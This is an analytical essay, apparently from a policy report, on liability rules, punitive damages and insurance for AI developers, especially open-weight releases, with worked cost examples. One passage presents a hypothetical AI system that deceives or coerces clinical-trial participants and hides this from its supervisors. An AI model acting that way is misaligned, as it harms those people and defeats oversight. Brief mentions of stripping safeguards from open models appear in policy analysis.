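Strict liability gives weak incentives when the possible harm far exceeds the developer's assets. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company with $5bn of assets and a 2% chance of causing a $200bn disaster. It can choose one of three safety programmes. The first costs $10m and lowers the chance to 1%, the second costs $50m and lowers it to 0.5%, and the third costs $200m and lowers it to 0.1%.

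Under strict liability, the company can lose at most $5bn in a disaster, so its expected total cost is

safety spending + chance of disaster × $5bn

Under negligence, the company pays only for safety if it meets the court's standard. Otherwise, it faces the same cost as under strict liability. The table compares the company's cost under strict liability and under two possible negligence standards with the cost to society.

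| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Company's cost, strict liability | Company's cost, court requires $50m programme | Company's cost, court requires $200m programme | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100m | $100m | $100m | $4bn |
| $10m | 1% | $60m | $60m | $60m | $2.01bn |
| $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $50m | $75m | $1.05bn |
| $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $200m | $200m | $400m |

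The $200m programme is best for society, but under strict liability the company chooses the $10m one. Upgrading to the $50m programme would cost the company another $40m but reduce the company's expected payment by only $25m, because other people would bear $195bn of the loss.

Negligence works better than strict liability if the court requires the $50m programme. The company then spends $50m and owes nothing even if the disaster happens, which is cheaper than spending $10m and remaining liable. Strict liability gives it less reason to spend the extra money, because more care only makes a payment less likely.

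Ramakrishnan argues that negligence also gives the company a significant incentive to adopt the $200m programme, but by his own figures that incentive is too weak. A court that weighed costs against benefits should require the programme, because the last $150m of spending prevents $800m of expected harm. The company would still rather spend $10m on the cheapest programme and accept a 1% chance of bankruptcy. It would need more than $30bn of assets before compliance became its cheapest option.

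The advantage of negligence also depends on how predictable courts are. Suppose the company would certainly lose in court if it chose the $10m programme, but would have a 50% chance of winning if it chose the $50m one. The expected total cost would then be $62.5m with the $50m programme and $60m with the $10m one. The company would choose the $50m programme only if its chance of winning with it were above 60%.

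Strict liability can work better when the company is much richer. A company with $50bn of assets would choose the $200m programme under strict liability because it has enough to lose. It would have no reason to spend more than $50m if a court required only the $50m programme.

Ramakrishnan sees a practical advantage in negligence: a company's lawyers can tell its managers that good testing and safeguards may save the business after a disaster. They can't make that argument under strict liability. But he warns that under either rule, a company that has caused a disaster and expects a ruinous judgment may rush out riskier products, because only large profits can save it and it has little left to lose.

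### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil agrees that ordinary damages cannot deter a developer from risking a disaster too large for it to pay for. Besides compulsory insurance, he proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. The developer would then pay for the risk of a disaster while it still had the money.

He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, deceives or coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10m in total. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

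0.002 × $1 trillion = $2bn

Each participant would therefore receive $20m in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

Punitive damages for near misses could fix the incentives of the company with $5bn. Under the $10m programme, its expected disaster harm is 1% of $200bn, or $2bn. If a near miss has a 50% chance of leading to a successful lawsuit, the award must be $4bn for the company to expect to pay $2bn, and the company can afford that award. The $200m programme would lower the expected punitive damages from $2bn to $200m, so it would be worth buying. But if the chance of such a lawsuit were only 10%, the award would have to be $20bn, which is more than the company has, and it would be judgment-proof again.

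Weil recognises that this depends on warning signs. If near misses are unlikely, the threat of paying for them has little effect. He also accepts that the cheapest way to prevent small accidents may do less to prevent a catastrophe, although he sees no strong reason to expect either problem.

Current American law is another obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their size relative to compensation. In Weil's example, punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. He thinks courts or legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement, but ordinary legislation could not remove a constitutional limit.

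Juries would also have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen. In the AXRP interview, Weil expects each side to bring its own experts. He argues that rough estimates are good enough if they are unbiased, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. He adds elsewhere that any policy on AI risk requires such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is reasonable, but the experts' estimates could differ widely. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the epidemic forecasts covered a 200-fold range.

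Near misses are harder to use as grounds for liability when the weights are open. A small crime committed with a downloaded model may reveal more about the criminal than about the AI system, unlike the failure in the clinical trial. If police stop a group from making a virus, that is an obvious near miss, but nobody is injured, so there may be nobody who can sue. A cyberattack on one hospital that could easily have spread to hundreds is a better candidate, because injured patients could sue. They would still have to find out which model was used, and if several groups of victims sued over the same release, courts would have to avoid making the developer pay repeatedly for the same risk.

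### Whether liability discourages testing

Liability can make it legally safer for a developer not to know how dangerous its model is. If the developer tests the model and finds that it is good at hacking, a victim of a cyberattack could use the results to show that the model could have caused the attack and that the developer knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying for AI because society depends on developers to discover the risks. Makers of cars and chemicals have similar incentives to avoid testing, but regulators can require them to test.

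Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only partly solve this. Victims would no longer have to prove fault, but evidence that a developer knew of a danger could still increase punitive damages and awards for suffering. Evidence that the model caused the harm would also become more costly to the developer, because a victim would have less left to prove.

Negligence lawsuits can also reveal information, because victims' lawyers have to investigate what the company knew and how it made its decisions. In one case Ramakrishnan describes, the family of a teenager who died by suicide alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. He cites research suggesting that damage to a company's reputation often deters it more than the money it pays.

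He proposes that legislatures increase damages for developers that fail to investigate and disclose harm, or that do not hire independent experts to look for risks. He doubts that this would fully offset the incentive to avoid testing, which is one reason he also wants regulation before release.

A developer cannot hide a dangerous ability in an open-weight model for long, because anyone can test the model after publication, as AISI did with K3.1 Pro. But by then the developer can no longer withdraw the weights, so testing before release matters even more than it does for a hosted model. A developer worried about lawsuits might choose not to produce evidence like Moonshot's own comparison.

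### Whether liability favours closed models

Another objection is that liability would burden open developers more than closed ones. A company that has published its weights cannot monitor or correct other people's copies, yet might have to pay for harm from those copies for years. Liability could therefore push companies to keep their models closed.

Difficulty in tracing harm may currently push developers to publish a model even when publishing does more harm than hosting. Suppose a model would cause $100m of harm if hosted and $500m if published. Victims can trace 60% of the harm from the hosted version, because the developer has logs, but only 10% of the harm from downloaded copies. If the developer must pay for all the harm that victims can trace, it expects to pay $60m if it hosts the model and $50m if it publishes it.

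If victims could trace all of the harm, the developer would pay $100m for hosting the model and $500m for publishing its weights. The objection would then be correct about the burden, but the extra $400m reflects harm that publishing adds. It is not obvious why strangers should bear that harm when the developer gave up the ability to monitor its model.

The objection is stronger when publishing has benefits that the developer doesn't capture. Suppose publishing earns the developer no more than hosting, but adds $450m of benefits for other people as well as the $400m of harm. Publishing is then better for society by $50m, but full strict liability gives the developer a strong reason to host instead. A negligence rule that counted those benefits, or a subsidy for them, could correct this. Exempting all open models from liability would also protect releases that do much more harm than good.

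Liability could also favour large companies over small ones, which find it harder to pay for lawyers even when they win. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier, to whom Weil (2025) responds in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues that a patchwork of state liability rules would put smaller developers at a disadvantage. For large harms, however, strict liability gives a small company less reason to be careful than a large one, unless the law also requires insurance. A start-up with $50m of assets cannot lose more than $50m, while Meta could lose billions over an identical release.

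### Whether responsibility should follow control

Some opponents of developer liability say that the person who controls a copy of a model should be responsible for what it does. Hay and Spier partly agree, and would make the user pay first because a manufacturer usually cannot observe or control how carefully people use its product. The manufacturer would pay only if the user could not pay in full.

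The same reasoning could extend liability to many other companies. Timothy McVeigh built the Oklahoma City bomb from fertiliser and diesel fuel and put it in a rented truck. Hay and Spier ask whether the fertiliser maker, the fuel company and the truck company should all be responsible for the 168 deaths, and leave the question open. An attack with an open model might involve a chipmaker, a cloud company, a website that distributed the weights and somebody who removed the model's refusals.

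In the AXRP interview, Weil suggests examining each company's step toward the harm separately. A company whose own step was abnormally dangerous would be strictly liable, and courts would judge the others by whether they took reasonable care. A service station can hardly tell which drivers plan to build a bomb. A model's developer has more control over the danger because it can test the model's hacking ability and remove some of it before release. A cloud company that ignores clear signs of an attack on its own machines may have even more control.

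The limits of the developer's control are therefore a good reason to hold it responsible only for what it could have discovered or changed before publishing. It would then be liable for inadequate testing, leaving out affordable precautions and publishing a model whose remaining danger clearly outweighed its benefits. It would be liable for abilities that someone else added later only if it should have expected them and could have made them harder to add.

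## Whether insurance could close the gap

A developer that could not pay for the harm from a disaster has too little reason to prevent one, whichever liability rule applies. Lawmakers could require developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer pays the victims when a court finds the developer liable. The developer would pay premiums every year whether or not anything went wrong, so even a remote risk of disaster would cost it money now. Victims could also recover more than the developer owns.

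### How a premium changes the developer's decision

An insurer has to charge enough to cover expected claims, its running costs, and a return for the investors who back its policies. If it can tell safe developers from unsafe ones, it can charge the safe ones less.

In Ramakrishnan's example, a company with $5bn of assets risked causing a $200bn disaster. Under strict liability, it chose a $10m safety programme, although the $200m one was best for society. Suppose the law now makes the company buy insurance on top of its own assets. The table assumes that victims always win in court, and that the insurer can see which programme the company uses and charges exactly what it expects to pay out.

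| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Company's cost, no insurance | Company's cost, $20bn of cover | Company's cost, $40bn of cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100m | $500m | $900m |
| $10m | 1% | $60m | $260m | $460m |
| $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $175m | $275m |
| $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $225m | $245m |

With $20bn of cover, the company moves up to the $50m programme. It would choose the $200m programme only if it had to buy more than $32.5bn of cover, which may be more than anyone would sell. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) estimates the limit for one company at about $20bn, based on the largest commercial policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear plants. Trout works for AIUC, a company that sells AI insurance.

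The effect on χ is easy to calculate. Without insurance, a developer with assets A could pay for at most A / L of a loss L. With cover of K, the limit becomes

χ ≤ (A + K) / L

If the loss were $1 trillion, $20bn of insurance cover would raise the most this company could pay from 0.5% of the loss to 2.5%. Other people would still bear the remaining 97.5%.

Insurance makes the most difference for small companies. Trout notes that Meta and Alphabet each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so either could pay $20bn without an insurer. He thinks a debt of that size would probably bankrupt start-ups such as Mistral, a French company that publishes open weights.

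### When insurance makes a developer less careful

Insurance can also weaken the incentive to take care, because the insurer pays for the policyholder's mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose a rich developer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1bn in damages, and $3m of extra testing would halve that chance. Without insurance, the testing saves an expected $5m, so the developer pays for it. With full insurance at a fixed price, the testing saves the developer nothing.

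The incentive returns if the insurer notices the testing and cuts the premium by $5m. A deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays, would also help. But in this example, without a discount, the deductible would have to exceed $600m to justify the testing, and the policy would then cover less than half of the loss.

Trout writes that insurers can also monitor policyholders, refuse to cover companies that do not follow certain safety practices, and refuse to pay claims when a policyholder has broken the terms. But refusing to pay a liability claim may leave the victim with nothing.

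These tools have outweighed moral hazard in some industries but not in others. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a success among American anaesthetists. Their professional society and malpractice insurers pooled confidential claims records, worked out what was going wrong, and recommended better practices. Doctors who adopted them paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though other advances in medicine presumably contributed.

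Cyber insurance has a worse record. Trout and colleagues report that companies sometimes bury an investigation's findings so that nobody can use them as evidence of negligence, and that insurers and policyholders who want to limit liability may prefer lawyers to safety engineers. Trout also cites critics who say that insurers reward companies for ticking boxes and underprice risks to win customers.

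Insuring open-weight models would resemble cyber insurance more than insurance for anaesthetists in one respect, which is that harm may be hard to trace to its source. A patient's family knows which anaesthetist was in the room, so a serious mistake is likely to produce a claim that insurers can learn from. If nobody can tell which model a criminal used, there is no claim for insurers to learn from.

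### Insurance without liability

Liability insurance covers only what the policyholder legally owes, so a company that never expects to pay for the harm it causes has no reason to buy it. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in response to the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. The draft, which concerned advanced AI models, had suggested that encouraging insurance could make companies bear the costs they impose on society. They added that requiring insurance by law would not solve the problem, because premiums would not reflect the risk if courts seldom made AI companies pay.

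In the invented example, compulsory insurance could raise the share of damages that the developer can pay from 50% to 100%. The chances of tracing the harm and of winning in court would stay at 20% each, so χ would rise only from 2% to 4%.

For the release that causes $700m of harm, the premium would be about $28m before the insurer's own costs. The developer gains $200m from the release, so it would still publish. Even if every victim who traced the harm won in court, the premium would be only $140m. Insurance would stop this release only if victims had at least a 29% chance of both tracing the harm and winning.

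Insurance also has the same faults as the liability rule it is based on. Premiums under strict liability could be high enough to stop a worthwhile release, while a careful developer could pay little under a negligence rule even if its release did a lot of damage.

### A proposal for developers that release weights

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access…?*, a paper on pandemic viruses, proposed changing liability and insurance together. Their model was nuclear power, where the owner of a plant is responsible for the damage it causes regardless of fault. The proposal works as follows:

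1. Lawmakers define a catastrophe by the number of deaths, the economic damage or both. They might use some fraction of the toll of COVID-19.
2. If people use a model's weights to cause a foreseeable catastrophe, the developer is liable, whoever carried out the attack. This applies whether the developer published the weights, leaked them by accident or failed to stop a thief.
3. The developer must have insurance for this liability. Releasing weights without it would bring severe criminal penalties.
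4. Insurers set premiums after outside experts have tested the model. A model with no feasible way of causing a catastrophe would cost nothing to cover, and more thorough tests would lower the premium by reducing the insurer's uncertainty.

Lawmakers could also cap the total liability.

This proposal meets Weil and Arnold's objection because it creates both the liability and the duty to insure against it. Developers could also no longer argue in court that a criminal caused the harm or that somebody else had modified the model. Developers of most small models would presumably pay little or nothing, which partly answers the worry that liability would crush open development.

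Several problems remain. Most fraud, fake sexual images and attacks on single hospitals would fall below any threshold based on a pandemic. Victims would still have to find out which model the attacker used. The harm would also have to be foreseeable, and Gopal and colleagues want evidence that the risk was known. This requirement could discourage a developer from looking for dangers, although an insurer that insisted on tests would counteract that effect.

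The criminal penalties would also let insurers block a release, since nobody could legally publish a model that no insurer would cover. That may be the right result for a model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus. But insurers might also refuse because they did not understand the model, or because too few developers wanted cover to make the business worthwhile. Trout suggests that a government could insure risks that private insurers will not take, and charge a premium based on the risk. Developers would then pay a premium instead of facing a ban, though someone would still have to calculate how much to charge.

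Trout has since proposed a narrower mandate for a few major AI developers. It is not specific to open weights and would cover only catastrophes. It would encourage developers to form a specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which its policyholders own together. It would also bar "pure captives", which are insurers that a company sets up to insure only itself. A developer insured this way would have no outsider checking its safety.

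A law requiring developers to carry insurance would have to state how much they need. Weil notes that regulators would have to estimate the most harm a given system was likely to cause, and thinks this would probably require better ways to test models. The law would also do nothing about copies of an uninsured model that a developer abroad had published.

### Whether insurers can estimate the frequency of harm

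*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) uses six conditions to judge whether private insurers can cover a risk. Losses should happen by chance, and insurers should be able to estimate how likely and how severe they are. One customer's loss should not make another's more likely. The largest possible loss should be limited, and there should be a price that both sides can accept. The policyholder should not cause losses on purpose or take more risks because it is insured.

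Insurers of open weights have nothing like the records of millions of crashes that car insurers use to estimate risk, because attackers can keep what they do with their own copies private, as *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) notes. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can do on their own doubles about every four months, so even a complete record of past losses would soon be a poor guide to future ones.

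Insurers could use indirect evidence. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers study the misuse of similar hosted models, monitor publicly posted derivative models, and share early warnings. Misuse of a hosted model may show what criminals want from AI, but it probably understates what they do with copies nobody monitors.

Open weights have one advantage for an insurer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that anyone can study the exact model. Before selling a policy, an insurer could hire experts to remove the model's refusals and train it further, as an attacker would. Rival insurers could check the results. With a hosted model, an insurer depends on the access the developer allows, and the developer may replace the model the following month.

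Trout and colleagues want insurers to use such tests in place of the missing claims data. The scores would help insurers rank models by danger, but would not give them the probability of a loss. An insurer that knew a model could break into 81% of the programs in a test would still have to guess how many criminals would use it, how many would succeed, and how many victims would trace the harm to the model.

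### Losses that happen together

An insurer stays solvent by selling many policies that are unlikely to produce claims at the same time. Suppose it sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1m claim. If the claims are independent, it can expect about 100 and will very rarely have more than 130, so it needs about $130m to pay them. If one shared flaw would trigger all the claims at once, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 10,000. The expected payout is $100m in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs $10bn to be able to pay every claim.

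A flaw in published weights can affect every copy and many derivative models, and criminals will not install a fix that makes the model less useful to them.

Hosting also creates shared risks. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies provide more than 80% of the hosted models that businesses use, so an outage or a bad update at one of them could affect thousands of policyholders at once. A business that runs its own copy avoids both risks. Some use of open weights may therefore make losses more independent for insurers that cover the businesses using AI, though an insurer that covers the developer's liability would still face claims that all arise from the same release.

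Leung and colleagues regard this kind of shared failure as the only truly new problem that AI creates for insurers. They found that none of the products they reviewed covers the combined losses when one model's failure affects many insurers at once.

### Losses without a limit in size or time

Companies usually renew insurance each year, but published copies of a model may cause harm for as long as anyone finds them useful. Suppose a release leads to $10m of expected claims in its first year, and that this amount falls by 30% each year afterward. The total is about $33m, so a premium for the first year would cover less than a third of it. The developer might then stop buying insurance, or go out of business, while people were still using the model.

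A law could instead require the developer to pay a single insurance premium at release, covering all future harm. The developer would then face the whole expected cost before making an irreversible decision. But the insurer would have to cover harm done decades later with tools that do not yet exist, and it would charge heavily for that uncertainty if it agreed at all.

Insurers also charge extra for rare, very large losses because they need money ready to pay for them. A policy with a 0.1% chance each year of a $10bn claim has an expected payout of $10m a year. If investors want an extra 3% a year for putting $10bn at risk, the insurer must pay them $300m a year, 30 times the expected payout. A large insurer can reduce this cost by using the same capital to back many unrelated risks. The premium could still be well above the expected harm, and could stop releases whose benefits exceed that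 harm.

A policy's wording may also limit the payout. Policies often set a maximum for each claim and treat related losses as one claim. In Trout's example, a data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, and an insurer with a $5m limit per claim would owe $5m in total. An insurer could argue that publishing a model was likewise a single act, however many people later misused it. After the attacks on the Twin Towers, billions of dollars depended on whether the two crashes counted as one event or two.

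Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50bn and almost none above that. Weil's proposal of punitive damages for near misses could address larger risks. He calculates that if there were 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, courts could use those cases to charge developers for harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there were only ten, the damages would probably be too small to deter the worst risks. But insurers would find punitive damages hard to cover, and Trout and colleagues note that limiting or banning them would make AI liability easier to insure. Lawmakers may therefore have to choose between wider insurance and punitive damages.

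### Control over how people use the model

Insurers that cannot estimate a risk well can sometimes control it. Trout and colleagues imagine the company that runs a hosted model sharing data with insurers, if the customer agrees. The data could show whether the customer has switched on the safety filters, how often those filters block requests, and how often an AI agent takes a risky action such as moving money. An insurer could then offer advice, raise the premium or end the cover.

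None of this works against a criminal with a private copy, because the insurer's customer is the developer, which cannot watch him or cut him off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that users can easily disable any monitoring tools that come with the weights, and that people have already trained thousands of open text models specifically to remove their safeguards. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse of AI, whether or not the weights are open.

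An insurer can influence a release only before publication, when it can insist that the developer filter the training data, pay outsiders to attack the model, give defenders early access or publish a smaller version. If the insurer raises the premium afterwards, the developer has almost no way to make the existing copies safer, though it might be more careful with its next model.

Insurance is more workable when a legitimate business runs an open model. A bank, for example, can record what its own copy does and show the records to an insurer, just as it could with a hosted model. Insurance could therefore work fairly well for accidents by known users but cover crimes by unknown users badly or not at all.

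### What insurers were selling in 2025 and 2026

Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in ordinary policies that did not mention AI. Insurers call this unintended cover "silent". It might include some harm from derivative models, because courts tend to side with the policyholder when a policy is ambiguous. But Trout thinks it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so they would not cover many of the worst cases.

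Insurers have begun to remove this silent cover. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard forms that many American insurers use. Since January 2026, it has offered forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition covers any system that learns from data and can create "content or responses", including text, images and code. Almost every open-weight model in this debate would fit that definition.

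One form excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. A narrower form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes only personal and advertising injury. If a developer's policy included the broader form, its insurer would probably refuse to pay the hospital patient in the earlier example. The narrower form would not exclude her claim, but it could exclude a claim from a woman whose face appeared in a fake sexual image.

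Insurers choose whether to use the forms. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them. Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own, such as the "absolute" AI exclusion that W. R. Berkley filed for several types of policy, including those that protect company directors. Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusions that insurers submitted.

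Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI, and Leung and colleagues list 14 of them. AIUC offers up to $50m of cover for companies that pass its audit, and Armilla raised its limit to $25m in January 2026. Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018, paying out when a model does worse than its seller guaranteed. Coalition helps businesses respond to deepfakes. These policies mostly protect companies that sell or use AI systems against errors, such as false statements, or against attacks on the companies.

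Leung and colleagues describe 14 products and mention no cover for harm that strangers do with models derived from weights the policyholder has published. They worked from public materials, mainly the insurers' own marketing, so they could have missed cover that a developer negotiated privately. The largest published limit, $50m, would cover only about 7% of the $700m of harm in the invented example, and it is 0.25% of the $20bn that Trout thinks insurers could provide.

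The shortage of cover is weak evidence that open weights are too dangerous to release. Insurers may see no demand, since a developer that expects to pay for almost none of the harm will not pay much to insure against it. The exclusions also apply to AI whether or not its weights are open. Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for insurers that would profit, think that if insurers shared data and agreed on standards, they could offer billions of dollars of cover by 2030 to businesses that use AI agents.

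### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when a serious accident could have cost more than any insurer or electricity company would pay. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to ensure there was money for victims and to encourage private companies to build reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance* describes two layers of cover. The owners of a large plant must first buy $500m of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large US reactors contribute to a pool. The two layers total more than $16bn, and the law now runs until the end of 2065.

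The owners pay into the second layer only after an accident. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each pays at most $24.7m per reactor per year, or about $2.3bn a year from 95 reactors. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body that supports the law, puts the total for one accident at about $16.1bn, so filling the second layer would take almost seven years. Victims could wait a long time for part of their money, but no single owner would suddenly owe billions.

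The total also caps what the industry owes. Congress would have to approve any compensation above it, and the act does not specify where the money would come from. This has not mattered so far because no American nuclear accident, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, has caused more damage to the public than the first layer could cover.

Opponents call the cap a subsidy. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an anti-nuclear campaign group, argues that the act gives electricity companies protection they could never buy on the market and leaves the public to pay for damage above the cap. The American Nuclear Society replies that the act has cost taxpayers very little. It adds in a background paper that many suppliers would probably have stayed out of the industry without a limit on liability, and that victims who win unlimited damages from a bankrupt company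 may still collect nothing.

Both sides can be right, because a promise to limit someone's losses is valuable even in years when nothing happens, just as fire insurance is in a year without fires. If an accident costing $100bn has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening somewhere in the country each year, and about $84bn of the loss would be above the cap, the protection is worth about $8.4m a year. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it is worth $84m. Critics are therefore right in principle to call the cap a subsidy, but its size depends on a probability that people dispute.

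Weil rejects a similar cap for AI. He thinks a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes, because a company has no financial reason to reduce harm beyond the cap. He also argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, while nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe.

The pool gives reactor owners even less incentive to prevent accidents than the cap suggests, because the owner of the reactor that failed would pay roughly $164m, the same as the owners of the other 94 would pay for each of theirs. But owners still have a strong reason for care, because an accident would also destroy their own plant. Trout and colleagues report that after Three Mile Island, companies realised how much they could lose this way. They set up a body to inspect one another's plants and a mutual to insure their property, and the most serious kinds of accident became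 much rarer, according to the same account. A developer whose published model helps someone start an epidemic loses no comparable asset.

Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer for the leading AI companies, with the government covering losses above its limit. If members had to pay for one another's disasters, they would have reason to inspect one another's models before release. But 95 reactors share the cost of the nuclear pool, and few companies release the weights of advanced models. If five of them had to fill a pool of the same size, each would owe about $3bn, which could bankrupt a start-up. Adding companies that host their models but keep the weights private would spread the cost, but those companies might object to insuring releases that they had chosen not to make.

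A cap would also affect large and small developers differently. Suppose victims win $100bn over a release. If the developer is a start-up with $5bn, a $16bn pool would give the victims more than three times what the start-up could pay. A company with $200bn could pay the full amount, but a $16bn cap would excuse it and the rest of the industry from paying $84bn.

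## Developers abroad and rules that apply before release

Liability and compulsory insurance affect only developers that a court can reach. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. A victim who wins a lawsuit in the United States can collect from whatever the developer owns there. To collect from property in China, she would have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment, and the court might refuse.

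In the invented example, the developer could pay half of the damages it owed. If victims could collect only a tenth as much from a developer abroad, χ would fall from 2% to 0.2%. The drop hardly matters under present law, because 2% is already too low to stop the release, but it would weaken any reform. If victims could trace 60% of the harm and courts always held the developer liable, a domestic developer would expect to pay $210m for the release that causes $700m of harm, and would withhold it. A foreign developer would expect to pay only $21m, and would still publish the model.

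The victims may also be in a third country. The chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) cite public reports that an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. The attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the attacker cannot pay, the banks would have to seek compensation from others, including the toolmaker and the model developer, which are both in China.

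A developer's location is less of an obstacle to lawsuits over AI-generated sexual images. The image-model developers Stability AI and Black Forest Labs are British and German, respectively, so many victims could sue them in courts that can seize their assets.

### When a rule only moves the harm

Economists call it leakage when a rule in one country moves harm abroad instead of preventing it. For example, a carbon tax may close a domestic steelworks while a foreign one increases its output. Similarly, a rule on open weights could lead a developer to move abroad, or lead its users to switch to a foreign rival, which would then have more reason to release its own weights.

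Stopping the release with $700m of harm costs the developer $200m and other people $400m in benefits, so society gains $100m. Let p be the chance that stopping it causes an equivalent release abroad. The rule is then worth

(1 − p) × $100m

to the world. Leakage shrinks this gain but cannot turn it into a loss, because the foreign developer earns the $200m instead.

The result is different for the country that makes the rule. If all the harm and public benefits fall within its borders, the rule is worth

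(1 − p) × ($700m − $400m) − $200m

The country loses the developer's profit either way, so it is worse off overall if p is above one-third. The world can also be worse off if the foreign developer is less careful. If the foreign developer's version caused $900m of harm, the rule would again do net harm if p were above one-third.

A foreign model that would have appeared anyway is not leakage, strictly speaking, but it also limits what a rule can achieve. How much it does so depends on which model is more capable. Commey adds up the rates at which an attacker could find a substitute through different channels:

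λ = λ(theft and other routes) + λ(foreign releases)

Suppose a rule stops a leading American company from publishing its best model. Foreign open models would match it after six months on average, roughly the delay that AISI measured for hacking, so attackers would get substitutes from abroad at a rate of 2 a year. Assume they would get substitutes from other sources at a rate of 0.3 a year. Then 32% of attackers would still have no substitute after six months, and 10% after a year. Without foreign releases, the figures would be 86% and 74%. The rule therefore delays attackers by months, which is valuable if defenders use the time.

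The same rule would achieve almost nothing against an American model weaker than Chinese ones already available, which is common. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the best American open model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese models, in a ranking that the House chairs used.

Leakage is also unlikely when a rule requires precautions that cost less than moving abroad. A developer that gains $200m from a release would rather spend $20m on filtering than give up the release. Moving would not help it much if it still had customers and property in the country it left.

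American rules would also prevent more harm if China restricted foreign access to its own models, because fewer substitutes would arrive from abroad. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a Chinese debate about export controls on the country's models, and the House chairs mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced ones.

### American companies that use Chinese models

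The House chairs, both Republicans, published their report on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation. They found that American companies choose Chinese open models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading closed ones. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the largest repository over the preceding year. *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) puts their share of global AI workloads at 30% by the end of 2025, up from 1% in late 2024.

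The chairs looked closely at three companies. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and one version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an outside developer worked it out. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run.

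The chairs fear a repeat of Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks until Congress set up a $5bn programme to remove equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash would need up to six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but could replace most of the others almost immediately.

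The chairs' 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The chairs also propose an American open-weight programme and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

The procurement limits might protect agencies from hidden flaws and from dependence on a rival country. They would do little for the patient in the attacked hospital, because they do not restrict which models criminals use. They also would not cost Chinese developers much immediate revenue, since Airbnb and DoorDash had paid them nothing. The limits would mainly remove benefits to legitimate users without reducing the harm from misuse. The bill of materials looks more useful for liability, because a person injured by a product could find out which model it contained.

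### Charging hosts and deployers

If victims can't recover damages from a developer abroad, the law could make companies within its jurisdiction pay instead. The EU's Product Liability Directive already lets victims of defective goods claim against the importer when the manufacturer is outside the EU. Weights that a user downloads directly may have no importer, so a similar rule for AI would have to cover other companies.

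The best candidate is a company that hosts the model for paying customers. It can see the traffic and close accounts, and it can pass on the cost of expected harm through its prices, as Hay and Spier's theory requires.

Suppose a host earns $100m a year from open models, and its customers cause $10m of harm that victims can trace to it. Screening would cost $3m and cut the harm to $2m. If the host were liable for the harm, it would screen, because its total cost would fall from $10m to $5m. It could recover that $5m by raising prices 5%, or about one cent per million tokens at the average price of open models that Nagle and Yue found in 2025. Without liability, it would have no financial reason to screen.

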